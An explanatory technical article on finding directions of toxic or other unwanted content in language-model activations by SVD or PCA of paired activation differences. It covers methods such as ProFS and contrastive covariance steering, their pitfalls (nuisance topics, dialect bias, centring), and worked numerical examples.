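# Principal component analysis of hidden activations for finding directions of unwanted content in language models

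## Hidden activations, concept directions and principal components

Principal component analysis of hidden activations is a technique for finding the directions in which a language model's internal numbers, called activations, shift when a text contains unwanted content, such as toxic language. A researcher runs the model on many pairs of texts, one toxic and one harmless but otherwise alike, and subtracts the harmless text's activations from the toxic text's. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard linear algebra method, then finds the few directions that account for most of these differences. Those directions are candidates for removal, weakening or monitoring.

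Finding the directions requires no further training of the model and often no more than a few hundred pairs. But the directions are estimates from a sample, so a different set of pairs may yield different ones. How much this matters depends on what the model computes, whether concepts correspond to directions at all, and which directions SVD finds.

### What a language model computes

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers; in GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million parameters, d is 1,024. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 24 of them in that model. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), which a course page of the Bau Lab credits with introducing the idea,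 describes the running vector as a residual stream: no layer replaces it, and each layer adds something to it. Every layer has two blocks, as a set of reader's notes, *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026), lays out. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), then works on each token separately. With x for the vector that enters the layer, and leaving out some rescaling,

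y = x + attention(x)

x′ = y + MLP(y)

and x′ goes on to the next layer. A hidden activation is the value of this vector for one token at one layer. For a whole text, researchers average the vectors of its tokens or take that of the last token.

The MLP block contains two weight matrices. The first turns y into a list of coefficients a₁, a₂, …, aₘ, by way of a simple non-linear function. The second holds the output weights, and the block's output is a weighted sum of its columns w₁, …, wₘ:

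MLP(y) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₘwₘ

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, follow earlier work in interpreting the first matrix as a pattern detector ("MLP-key") and the second as a store of concepts ("MLP-value"). Whether or not this interpretation is right, the block can add only combinations of the second matrix's columns, apart from a fixed offset in some models. Removing a direction from every column therefore stops the block from adding anything along that direction, except through the offset.

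After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector h by an output embedding eⱼ for each token j in its vocabulary. The products are scores, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

P(j) = exp(eⱼ·h) / Σᵢ exp(eᵢ·h)

Perplexity, the usual check that an edited model still handles ordinary text, comes from these probabilities. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability of the N tokens t₁, …, t_N that the text contains:

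perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σₙ log P(tₙ given the preceding tokens) )

Suppose a model gave four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, the same as for an even guess among four tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Uppaal and colleagues measured a perplexity of 29.70 for the unedited GPT-2 medium on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

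### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis says that concepts such as toxicity have their own directions in activation space, though this architecture doesn't guarantee that they do. The idea goes back to a 2013 observation that the word vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed vector converted male words into female ones. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the modern wording to Elhage and colleagues, who wrote in 2022 that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. In a broader version of the hypothesis, a concept has a low-dimensional subspace, meaning all the combinations of a few directions.

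The idea that networks represent features as linear directions is still a hypothesis. The strong form, that every feature a network uses has a linear direction, already has counterexamples. Several transformers arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some arrange numbers in a spiral. The weak form is that only some features have directions. Lee and colleagues object that this version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the "some". They would prefer each claim to specify a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. An experiment on a small model trained on Othello games shows why the definition of the feature matters. Linear classifiers identified black and white pieces from the hidden activations with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but the same kind of classifier distinguished "my" pieces from "your" pieces with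 99 per cent accuracy.

Circular features are less of a problem for a method that uses subspaces than for one that uses a single direction, because a circle lies in a plane. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, treat such two-dimensional features as compatible with linearity. A concept whose direction changed from topic to topic would be a worse problem, because no small subspace would contain it.

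Two further gaps matter for removing unwanted content. Lee and colleagues distinguish between whether a feature can be linearly recovered from an activation and whether the model's later computation uses it. A successful classifier is evidence only for the first. They also point out that the mathematical arguments for linear structure cover only the final layer, while experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Editing the middle layers therefore has experimental support but no mathematical proof behind it. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, raise another concern based on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. If so, feature directions cannot all be at right angles, and a change along one may disturb others.

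### Singular vectors, principal components and projections

Let D be the difference matrix. It has one row for each of n contrastive pairs (two texts meant to differ only in whether they contain the concept), and each row is the activation of the first text minus that of the second. SVD factors it as

D = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns v₁, v₂, … of V are the right singular vectors. They are orthogonal unit vectors in the same d-dimensional space as the activations, so they can serve as concept directions. The diagonal of Σ holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0, which measure how much of D lies along each direction. The first right singular vector is the unit vector v that maximizes ‖Dv‖, and σ₁ is that maximum. Each later one does the same among unit vectors orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The right singular vectors are also the eigenvectors of DᵀD, with eigenvalues σᵢ², so σᵢ² divided by the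 sum of all the squared singular values is the share of the differences that direction i accounts for.

For example, two pairs in two dimensions might have difference rows (2.2, 4.6) and (3.8, 3.4). The first right singular vector is (0.6, 0.8), and both rows have a component of 5 along it. The second is (−0.8, 0.6), and the rows have components of 1 and −1 along it. The squared singular values are 25 + 25 = 50 and 1 + 1 = 2, so the first direction accounts for 50/52, or about 96 per cent, of the rows' total squared length.

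Once a researcher has kept the first k directions, the projection matrix

P = v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ + … + vₖvₖᵀ

picks out the part of any vector that lies in their span. Px is that part, and x − Px, or (I − P)x, is what remains after its removal. With k = 1 in the example, the activation x = (2, 1) has the inner product 2 with (0.6, 0.8), so Px = (1.2, 1.6) and the remainder is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along the removed direction.

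Textbook principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average row from D and then finds the directions of largest variance, called principal components. Many papers use "PCA" both for this centred procedure and for the plain SVD of D, which is uncentred. The plain SVD describes a subspace through the origin, but *The Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2020) points out that centred PCA describes one that need not pass through it. In the example, the average row is (3, 4), and subtracting it leaves variation only along (−0.8, 0.6), the direction that accounted for 4 per cent before.

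The average row can also serve as a concept direction without any SVD, and is then called the mean difference. Yao and colleagues point out that PCA ranks directions by variance, which depends on how one measures length, while the mean difference needs no such measure. Stretching the example tenfold along (−0.8, 0.6) changes the squared singular values to 200 for that direction and 50 for the other, which reverses their order but leaves the mean difference at (3, 4). This objection to PCA is strongest for the vectors inside attention blocks, which a model can rescale without changing its output. A model cannot rescale the residual stream in the same way.

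### Reading a direction through the vocabulary

To find out what a singular vector v might represent, researchers treat it as a final activation, multiply it by each token's output embedding eⱼ, and list the tokens with the highest scores eⱼ·v. The tokens with the lowest scores are worth checking too, because SVD does not fix the sign of v.

Uppaal and colleagues did this for layer 14 of GPT-2 with 500 pairs. The top tokens for the first right singular vector were obscenities. The second gave milder ones, such as "damn" and "stupid", along with "really" and "kinda". The third gave "disclaimer" and "Opinion" and the fourth "nation" and "globalization", which the researchers attributed to topic. The corpus mean, which is the average activation over the harmless texts, scored highest on commas, "and" and "the". The decomposition therefore returned both the concept and some nuisance variation,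 meaning differences within pairs that are unrelated to toxicity.

One weakness of this reading is that the output embeddings are meant for the final vector, while later layers still process a direction taken from layer 14. Yao and colleagues argue that vectors from different points of a model need an explicit map between them, even when they have the same length. The residual stream partly justifies skipping that map, since what one layer adds stays in the sum unless later layers cancel it. Still, a list of top tokens can suggest what a direction does but cannot prove it.

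### From word embeddings to edited weights

The method predates today's language models. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues applied it to word embeddings, which give each word one vector regardless of context. They took ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", computed the difference within each pair, and found that one principal component explained most of the variance. Ten random vectors in 300 dimensions showed no dominant component. Their general formula subtracts the average of each set from the words in it; for sets of two words, this amounts to an uncentred SVD of the pair differences. They then removed the gender component from words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse". *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* (2020) later stated the hypothesis behind this step explicitly,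 that a linear subspace can represent gender bias in word embeddings.

Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, applied the idea to small recurrent language models. They stacked half the difference of each word pair into a matrix, kept enough right singular vectors to capture 50 per cent of the variation, and penalised the embeddings during training for any component in that subspace. They measured the effect by regressing the gender bias of words in generated text on the bias of the same words in the training text. On WikiText-2, a light penalty lowered the slope from 0.29 to 0.20 and barely changed perplexity, from 67.67 to 67.78. A penalty a hundred times heavier brought the slope back to 0.27 and raised perplexity to 69.56. Bordia and Bowman also cite a limitation of the whole approach, found by Gonen and Goldberg. Removing a gender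 direction leaves the arrangement of neutral words in space almost unchanged, and a classifier can still detect the bias from it.

Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021) next applied PCA to toxicity in *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace*. They took sentences and copies with the offensive words masked, passed both through BERT, which encodes text but does not generate it, and applied PCA to the differences. They then tested whether a classifier could still detect toxicity after they projected out the resulting directions. They deliberately did not test generated text. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, extended the method to chat models and to concepts such as honesty and power-seeking. They called the first principal component a "reading vector". They took its inner product with an activation to detect the concept, and added it to activations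 or projected it out to change the model's behaviour. They reported that sets of 5 to 128 example texts were typically enough.

Uppaal and colleagues intervened on weights instead of activations. Their method, ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces, ICLR 2025), models an activation as the sum of frequent-word, toxic, context and noise parts. It then removes the estimated toxic subspace from the MLP output weights. With 500 pairs, it cut the toxicity score of GPT-2 medium from 48.0 to 26.8 per cent.

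This later work follows a common five-step pipeline. A researcher first collects pairs of texts that differ, as far as possible, only in the unwanted content. The model then processes both texts of each pair, and the differences between their hidden activations at a chosen layer form the rows of D. SVD or PCA turns D into an ordered list of directions. The researcher selects some of these by their singular values, their top tokens or their effect on held-out data. Finally, the researcher projects the selected directions out of activations or weights, adds a vector during generation, or uses an inner product as a detector.

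## Building the matrix of activation differences

SVD can find only what is in the rows of the difference matrix D. Three decisions determine those rows: which texts to pair, which layer to read, and how to combine the activations of many tokens into one vector. If the two texts in a pair differ in topic or length as well as toxicity, the row also contains those differences, and SVD does not identify which differences come from toxicity.

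### Making the pairs

The pairs behind ProFS come from a study of a different question. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, wanted to know how direct preference optimization (DPO) makes GPT-2 medium less toxic. DPO is a training method that raises the probability of preferred texts and lowers that of rejected ones, so they needed matched texts, and they generated 24,576 pairs. Each pair starts from a WikiText-2 sentence, which serves as the prompt. For the harmless text, GPT-2 continued the prompt by greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. For the toxic text, they continued the same prompt with PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models), which uses a classifier to guide generation. PPLM aims at the distribution

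P(text given toxic) ∝ P(text) · P(toxic given text)

where the language model supplies the first factor and the classifier the second. In practice it computes which change in the hidden activations would raise the classifier's toxicity rating, and shifts the activations that way as it generates the text.

The classifier was a linear probe, a single vector whose inner product with an activation gives a toxicity score. Lee, Bai and colleagues used the Jigsaw dataset of 561,808 online comments to train it on GPT-2's last-layer activations, averaged over the tokens of each comment. It reached 94 per cent accuracy on held-out comments.

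Only the prompts for the harmless texts are extracts from WikiText-2, although Uppaal and colleagues describe the texts themselves that way. One harmless text they print contains "from artists to journalists to musicians to actors to actors", a repetition typical of greedy decoding. Unmodified greedy decoding produced the harmless half of each pair, while PPLM produced the toxic half by altering the model's activations. Any trace this difference leaves in the texts recurs in row after row of the matrix, just as toxicity does. The construction is also partly circular. PPLM pushed the toxic texts towards a high score on a linear probe of GPT-2, which favours a linear toxicity direction in that model. Finding one is therefore weaker evidence for the linear representation hypothesis than it would be with texts written by people.

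Other ways of making pairs keep more of the text constant. Wang, Sudhakar and Ji mask only the offensive words in a sentence, although the mask then becomes a constant difference between the two versions. Zou and colleagues put the contrast into a prompt template. To find a direction for honesty, they place the same statement after an instruction to act as an honest person and after an instruction to act as a dishonest one, and compare the activations. But the row then reflects how the model processes an instruction to be dishonest, which may differ from how it processes dishonest text.

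Existing preference data usually gives less control. Uppaal and colleagues also applied ProFS to 500 pairs from HH-Golden, a chat dataset whose compilers replaced the preferred reply in each pair with one from GPT-4. The rows of the matrix therefore reflect GPT-4's style as well as whatever makes its replies less harmful. The edited model's replies were judged by GPT-4o mini, a model from the same family, so the verdicts can't distinguish replies that are less harmful from replies that are only closer to GPT-4's style.

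Lee, Bai and colleagues built a matrix for SVD without paired texts, by stacking the 128 MLP output weight vectors with the highest cosine similarity to the toxicity probe. This avoids having to match texts, but the result depends entirely on the probe and the comments used to train it.

### Layer, token and pooling

Each layer of a model has its own difference matrix. ProFS builds one for every layer from a chosen starting layer to the top, on the grounds that lower layers process shallow features of text and higher layers process its meaning. For GPT-2 medium, Uppaal and colleagues give the starting layer as 11 in their description of the experiments, but write in their implementation notes that they edited layers 15 to 24. Layer 14, the source of their lists of top tokens, is included only if the starting layer is 11.

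Researchers choose different layers even for the same model. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, take activations from layer 15 of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B, because earlier studies had found that similar layers work for steering many behaviours. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use layer 25, because deeper layers tend to capture complex concepts better. Neither reason is strong enough to choose a layer for a new concept without testing it.

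The next decision is how to get one vector from a text of many tokens. Xenos and colleagues average the activations over all tokens, which is called mean pooling. Its effect on pairs with a common opening can be worked out exactly. In GPT-2, each token receives information only from earlier tokens, so the tokens of a common opening have identical activations in both texts. If the opening has p tokens and the whole texts have T⁺ and T⁻ tokens, the difference between the averages is

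x⁺ − x⁻ = (1/T⁺ − 1/T⁻) Σ_{s≤p} h_s + (1/T⁺) Σ_{s>p} h⁺_s − (1/T⁻) Σ_{s>p} h⁻_s

When the two texts are equally long, their shared opening cancels in the difference. If they share 5 tokens and have lengths of 20 and 25, the summed activation of the shared tokens is multiplied by 1/20 − 1/25 = 1/100, so 5 per cent of their average activation stays in the row. If toxic texts tend to be shorter, this remainder has the same sign in most rows, and the supposed toxicity direction partly reflects length.

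Mean pooling also dilutes short signals. If a 20-token text contains one obscenity and the activations of the other tokens hardly change, only a twentieth of the obscenity's effect reaches the average.

Taking only the last token avoids the dilution, but the difference then depends heavily on the final word. In the first pair that Uppaal and colleagues print, the harmless text breaks off after "It" and the toxic one ends with a full stop, so a last-token difference would compare a pronoun with a punctuation mark. The last token works better with prompt templates than with free continuations, because templates end every text with the same words.

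SVD also weights each row by its squared length, so a pair whose activations differ twice as much as another's has four times the influence on the singular vectors, whatever the reason for the difference. Rescaling all rows to length 1 would prevent this, but it would give pairs with nearly identical activations, whose differences may be mostly noise, as much weight as the pairs that differ most clearly.

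### The ProFS factor model

Uppaal and colleagues justify the subtraction with a model from factor analysis, a branch of statistics that explains many measurements by a few hidden quantities. For pair i, it writes the activations of the toxic and the harmless text as

xᵢ⁺ = aᵢ⁺μ + Bfᵢ + Cgᵢ + uᵢ⁺

xᵢ⁻ = aᵢ⁻μ + Cgᵢ + uᵢ⁻

Here μ is the corpus mean, and the numbers aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the amounts of it in each text. The k columns of B are toxic directions, and fᵢ lists how much of each the toxic text contains. The columns of C are context directions, such as topics, with amounts gᵢ. The vectors uᵢ⁺ and uᵢ⁻ are noise. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

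xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ⁻ = (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)μ + Bfᵢ + (uᵢ⁺ − uᵢ⁻)

The context term cancels in the difference because gᵢ is the same for both texts in the model. The toxic term remains in full. The corpus mean remains in proportion to the difference between its amounts in the two texts, and ProFS projects it out before the SVD. The noise also remains, and if the two noise vectors are independent and have equal variance, their difference has twice the variance of either.

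In a three-dimensional example, the corpus mean lies along the first axis, toxicity along the second and context along the third. If the toxic text has the activation (5, 2, 3) and the harmless one (4, 0, 3), the row is their difference, (1, 2, 0). Removing the component along the corpus mean leaves (0, 2, 0), which lies entirely along the toxicity axis.

Let B* be the toxic directions after removal of their components along μ, F the matrix with rows fᵢ, and E the remaining noise. The whole matrix is then

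D* = F B*ᵀ + E

Without noise, every row is a combination of the k columns of B*, so the first k right singular vectors span the same space as those columns. This holds only if the pairs contain all k kinds of toxicity in varying proportions. For example, PCA cannot find a separate direction for threats in a dataset that has obscenities but no threats. With noise, the first k right singular vectors still give the closest approximation to D* that k directions allow, but the subspace that best fits the data isn't necessarily the one closest to the true toxic subspace.

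Some of the model's simplifications do no damage, such as giving the harmless text no toxic component. If that text did contain a little toxicity, the row would hold the difference between two toxic components, which still lies in the span of B. The assumption of a shared context is much more important because the justification for subtracting depends entirely on it.

### When the context is not shared

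If the toxic text has context amounts gᵢ⁺ and the harmless one has gᵢ⁻, the row gains a term C(gᵢ⁺ − gᵢ⁻). In the example above, if the toxic text had 6 units of context instead of 3, the row would change from (0, 2, 0) to (0, 2, 3) and contain more context than toxicity.

Such differences are likely in the ProFS pairs, because the two texts in each pair share only their opening words. In one pair that Uppaal and colleagues print, the harmless text says that national netball associations have adopted a policy on investigations after a scandal, while the "toxic" text says that they have cancelled an upcoming World Series. In another, the harmless text about a comic duo describes a trip to a family farm, and the "toxic" one praises some episodes of a series. Neither "toxic" text contains an insult or an obscenity. The four printed pairs are too few to estimate how common such texts are in the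 full dataset, but Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge that some of the toxic texts are not entirely toxic. They add that ProFS still reduces toxicity. The leading directions must contain a good deal of toxicity for the edit to work, but this result doesn't show what else they contain.

The SVD gives further evidence that the context does not fully cancel. The third and fourth singular vectors of the GPT-2 differences had topical top tokens such as "globalization", and D could not contain topic directions if the context had fully cancelled.

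The harm from this nuisance variation depends on whether it is random or systematic. Suppose every toxic text adds 2 along the toxic direction, and the topics of a pair differ by +3 or −3 along a topic direction, equally often. The mean square is 4 along the toxic direction and 9 along the topic direction, so the first singular vector is the topic direction and the second is the toxic direction. Adding more pairs doesn't help, because squares do not cancel. The mean difference works better here because positive and negative topic differences average out, so it tends to (2, 0), which lies entirely along the toxic direction.

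If 90 per cent of the pairs instead differ by +3 in topic and 10 per cent by −3, the average topic difference is 2.4 and the mean difference is (2, 2.4). The cosine with the toxic direction is then 0.64 for the mean difference and 0.52 for the first singular vector. Averaging no longer removes the topic, and neither method can separate it from toxicity.

Pairs without a toxic text make this problem worse because their rows contain only context and noise. If half the pairs in the example were like this, the mean square along the toxic direction would fall from 4 to 2, while the value along the topic direction would stay at 9.

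### Dialect and identity terms

Some nuisance variation affects particular groups of people. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification techniques to GPT-2 medium: further training on harmless text, PPLM, a second language model that guides generation (GeDi), and output filtering. They compared harmless tweets containing markers of African-American English with equivalents in what they call White-Aligned English. They also tested harmless tweets that mention minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

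The three techniques that change the model's probabilities raised perplexity on all harmless tweets, but more on some kinds than others. PPLM raised it by a factor of 2.1 on White-Aligned English and 4.3 on tweets with identity terms. The unmodified GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English, and GeDi's strongest setting raised that ratio to almost 400. That setting is extreme, since GeDi's default strength made perplexity nearly infinite. But the gap widened with the strength of detoxification for every technique whose strength Xu and colleagues varied. Crowdworkers also judged continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect, and the detoxified models did worse on the African-American English prompts in topic, fluency and style.

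Xu and colleagues trace this to the labelled data. Annotators who do not know African-American English often misjudge it as toxic, and many toxic comments target minorities, so identity terms occur more often in texts labelled toxic. A classifier trained on such labels learns both correlations. Later that year, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) similarly reported that toxicity classifiers were more likely to flag tweets in African-American English, and that detoxification reduced a model's ability to predict that dialect more than its ability to predict White-Aligned English. The loss was higher for African-American English even before detoxification (5.53 against 4.77), probably because the dialect made up only 0.07 per cent of the documents in the training corpus.

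Neither study examined a method based on SVD. But PPLM generated the ProFS pairs using a probe trained on toxicity labels. Xu and colleagues blame this kind of data, although they used a different Jigsaw collection. If the probe gives higher scores to African-American English or to mentions of minorities, PPLM will put more of them into the toxic texts, and the difference rows will contain them. Projecting out the leading directions would then remove some of the model's ability to write harmless text of that kind. The WikiText-2 perplexity that Uppaal and colleagues report would not show this loss, because encyclopedia articles contain little dialect.

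There are small signs of such mixing. In one printed ProFS pair, which begins with a television advertisement, the harmless version features Donald Trump Jr. and the obscene version features the rapper Snoop Dogg, so the difference row also reflects a change of person and race. Lee, Bai and colleagues performed an SVD on toxic weight vectors, and the top tokens for the third direction included "girlfriends" and words for women's bodies. They call this direction particularly gendered and attribute that to the dataset and the model. A simple test of the whole set would be to build difference rows from harmless tweets and their equivalents in another dialect, and measure how much of each row lies in the toxic subspace.

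### Removing a planted topic

Xenos and colleagues tested how a skewed mix of topics affects a concept direction by deliberately skewing a dataset. They used ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark in which a model must work a concept, such as fishing or dog training, into answers to unrelated instructions. A language model rates each answer for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, each from 0 to 2, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. They sorted the instructions into five topic clusters by their activations, then built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90 per cent of its examples from a single cluster.

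The uncorrected steering vector was the mean activation of a concept's examples minus the average of all the class means. It scored 0.565 with the balanced data and 0.306 with the skewed data, a fall of 46 per cent. Its cosine with the topic direction reached 0.849, so about 72 per cent of its squared length lay along that direction. When Xenos and colleagues used the topic labels to remove that direction from the vector, the score rose to 0.583, which is good evidence that the topic component caused the loss. Their own method, contrastive covariance steering, scored 0.543 on the skewed data without any topic labels, which closed about 86 per cent of the gap in score between the uncorrected vector and the one with the topic removed. Its cosine with the topic direction was 0.071.

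The experiment used class means rather than singular vectors of pair differences, and few real datasets are likely to be so skewed. Still, the mechanism is the same as in the worked example above, where a systematic topic difference affected both the mean difference and the first singular vector.

The method works as follows. Let m be the average of all class means. For each class c, compute the scatter matrix

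S_c = average over class c of (h − m)(h − m)ᵀ

It measures how far the activations h of that class lie from m in each direction, either because they vary or because the whole class is displaced. For a target class t, such as texts about fishing, subtract the average scatter of the other classes with a weight r:

A = S_t − r · (average of S_c over the other classes)

The top k eigenvectors of A form the columns of a matrix W. The steering vector is WWᵀ(m_t − m), the target's displacement from the common mean projected onto those k directions.

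Suppose the target has a scatter of 4 along the concept direction and 9 along a topic direction, while the other classes have 1 and 9. The topic ranks first when r = 0, as in ordinary PCA, but setting r = 1 changes the values to 3 and 0, so the concept ranks first.

The idea comes from contrastive PCA, which Abid and colleagues published in 2018 to find patterns in a target dataset that a background dataset lacks. Contrastive PCA takes the top eigenvectors of the target's covariance matrix minus a multiple of the background's. Xenos and colleagues replace the single background with several classes. They also replace covariance with scatter about a common mean, so a direction ranks lower if another class is displaced from that mean along it, even when that class varies little.

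The method requires other labelled classes that vary along the nuisance direction. If the other classes in the example had a topic scatter of 1 instead of 9, the topic would get a value of 8 and rank first. For toxicity, the subtraction can filter out dialect only if some other class contains dialect, for example a collection of harmless texts in African-American English. For paired data, a natural background would be differences between two harmless continuations of the same prompt, which contain topic and noise but no toxicity. Xenos and colleagues worked with classes instead of pairs and did not try this. They tested topical concepts, personality traits, emotions and truthfulness, but not toxicity.

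The method does not need many extra classes. On 20 AxBench concepts, most of the benefit came from the first 5 to 10. The average score was 0.811 with 10 extra classes and 0.814 with 20, and it declined with 50. The weight r is harder to set. Xenos and colleagues chose it by cross-validation for each concept, and on AxBench the chosen values ranged from 0 to 300. For five of the 21 combinations of model and emotion, the best value was 0, which removes the contrast. Estimates of the scatter matrices also become unreliable with very few examples per class, which matters because the method's appeal is that it needs little data.

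### Filtering with sparse autoencoders

Zhao and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to remove nuisance variation without extra classes. This separate network converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds the activation from them. Ideally, each latent represents one recognisable feature. The autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 latents for an activation with 4,096 dimensions.

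The procedure begins by encoding all positive and negative examples of a concept. For each latent j, it computes the absolute difference between the two class averages,

|average of a_j over positives − average of a_j over negatives|

The method keeps the k latents with the largest differences, sets the others to zero, and rebuilds every activation from what is left. It also adds back the part of the original activation that the autoencoder could not reconstruct, so any nuisance variation in that part remains. It then computes the concept direction from the rebuilt activations in the usual way.

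Zhao and colleagues tried this on six concepts, including sycophancy and refusal, with 50 test prompts each. Their success rate is the increase in the share of answers that show the desired behaviour after steering. For the mean difference, the best filtered version beat the unfiltered one on five of the six concepts. On sycophancy, the rate rose from 16 to 26 per cent. However, the best version was chosen separately for each concept from four values of k, and a single prompt changes the rate by 2 percentage points. With the same k for all six concepts, the average rate was between 19.0 and 23.3 per cent, compared with 19.7 without filtering. For linear probes, filtering lowered the average at every value of k, from 17.3 per cent to between 12.3 and 16.3. When Zhao and colleagues put the discarded latents back in increasing amounts, success rates generally fell, which supports their view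 that those latents are mostly noise.

The selection rule keeps whatever differs most between the two classes, so a topic that occurs mainly in the toxic texts would pass the filter as easily as toxicity. The filter can remove variation that is similar in both classes, but this does little for a mean difference, where such variation largely averages out anyway. Since the autoencoder rebuilds activations linearly, the filter only drops the smallest terms of the sum that makes up the mean difference. An SVD of pair differences might gain more, because random topic differences don't average out there and can outrank the concept, but Zhao and colleagues tested only mean differences and probes. Their filter also requires an autoencoder trained for the specific model and layer, which many models lack.

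## Centring, signs and the mean difference

"PCA of differences" can refer to several calculations, which can return different directions from the same difference matrix D. The result depends on whether researchers subtract the average row first and whether every row is toxic minus harmless or some are reversed. Either choice can produce a direction that captures nuisance variation instead of the concept.

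### What centring removes

Let dᵢ be row i of D, m the mean difference, and eᵢ = dᵢ − m the deviation of row i from it. The right singular vectors of D are the eigenvectors of DᵀD/n, which is the average of dᵢdᵢᵀ over the n pairs. Statisticians call this matrix the uncentred second moment. Substituting m + eᵢ for dᵢ gives

DᵀD/n = mmᵀ + mēᵀ + ēmᵀ + (1/n) Σᵢ eᵢeᵢᵀ

where ē is the average deviation. It is zero by definition, so the two middle terms vanish. The last term is the covariance matrix C of the differences, and therefore

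DᵀD/n = C + mmᵀ

Centred PCA finds the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix C, while uncentred SVD finds those of C + mmᵀ, where m is the average shift from harmless to toxic text. Centred PCA therefore removes this shift before computing any directions, even though the shift is the most obvious candidate for the concept.

Suppose four pairs have these differences, with the concept on the first axis and nuisance variation on the second:

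(4, 1), (4, −1), (4, 3), (4, −3)

The mean difference is (4, 0). The mean squares along the two axes are 16 and 5, and the cross products cancel, so

C + mmᵀ = diag(16, 5) and C = diag(0, 5)

Uncentred SVD returns the first axis, which is the concept, whereas centred PCA returns the second, which is unrelated to it. The share of variation that a component explains does not show which direction is correct, because the correct one accounts for 16/21 (76 per cent) of the uncentred total and the wrong one for 100 per cent of the centred total.

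The four points all lie on a vertical line 4 units from the origin. Centred PCA can place its line anywhere in the plane, so it finds this one and fits the points perfectly. But the concept is in the line's distance from the origin, and a principal component gives only the line's direction. Uncentred SVD has to use a line through the origin, which fits the points less well but runs towards them.

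Gallagher, O’Sullivan and Palacios (2020) explain in *The Effect of Data Centering on PCA Models* that, without centring, the first component can point in the direction of the data's mean, although it is not the mean itself. It does so exactly when m is an eigenvector of C, as in the example, and ‖m‖² is large enough to put that direction first. Otherwise the first singular vector is a compromise between the mean and the largest variation around it. In the earlier example with a constant toxic shift and topic differences split 90 to 10, the cosine with the toxic direction was 0.52 for the first singular vector and 0.64 for the mean difference. For centred PCA it is 0, because a shift that is the same in every pair has no variance.

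Centred PCA can still find a concept if its strength varies between pairs. The differences (2, 1), (2, −1), (6, 1) and (6, −1) also have the mean (4, 0), but their covariance is diag(4, 1), so the first component is the concept axis. Toxicity may well behave like this, since some texts contain one mild insult and others a string of obscenities. Centred PCA would then succeed only if the pairs covered a wide enough range of toxicity.

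### Reversed pairs

Now swap the two texts in the second and fourth pairs of the first example. The differences become

(4, 1), (−4, 1), (4, 3), (−4, 3)

Since (−d)(−d)ᵀ = ddᵀ, the uncentred second moment is still diag(16, 5), and uncentred SVD still returns the concept axis. But the mean difference is now (0, 2), perpendicular to the concept axis. Subtracting its outer product with itself, diag(0, 4), from the second moment leaves a covariance of diag(16, 1), so centred PCA now returns the concept axis too.

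| Procedure | Original pairs | Second and fourth pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (4, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Uncentred SVD | concept axis | concept axis |
| Centred PCA | nuisance axis | concept axis |

Labelling errors can thus improve centred PCA. If annotators reverse each pair of a large dataset independently with probability q, the mean difference shrinks to (1 − 2q)m. The second moment stays the same, so the covariance becomes

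C + mmᵀ − (1 − 2q)²mmᵀ = C + 4q(1 − q)mmᵀ

With differences distributed as in the example, the value along the concept axis is 64q(1 − q), which exceeds the nuisance value of 5 once the error rate q passes about 8.5 per cent. Centred PCA therefore returns the nuisance axis below that rate and the concept axis above it. At q = 1/2 it returns the same axis as uncentred SVD, while the mean difference is zero.

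ProFS uses uncentred SVD, and Uppaal and colleagues cite its invariance to sign flips to explain why it tolerates wrong labels. They reversed the labels of a growing share of 500 pairs. Even with half the labels wrong, ProFS reduced toxicity about as well as before, while DPO did much worse. Their simplified analysis suggests that this is because DPO's first training step averages one term per pair, and swapping a pair's two texts reverses the sign of its term, so wrong labels cancel right ones.

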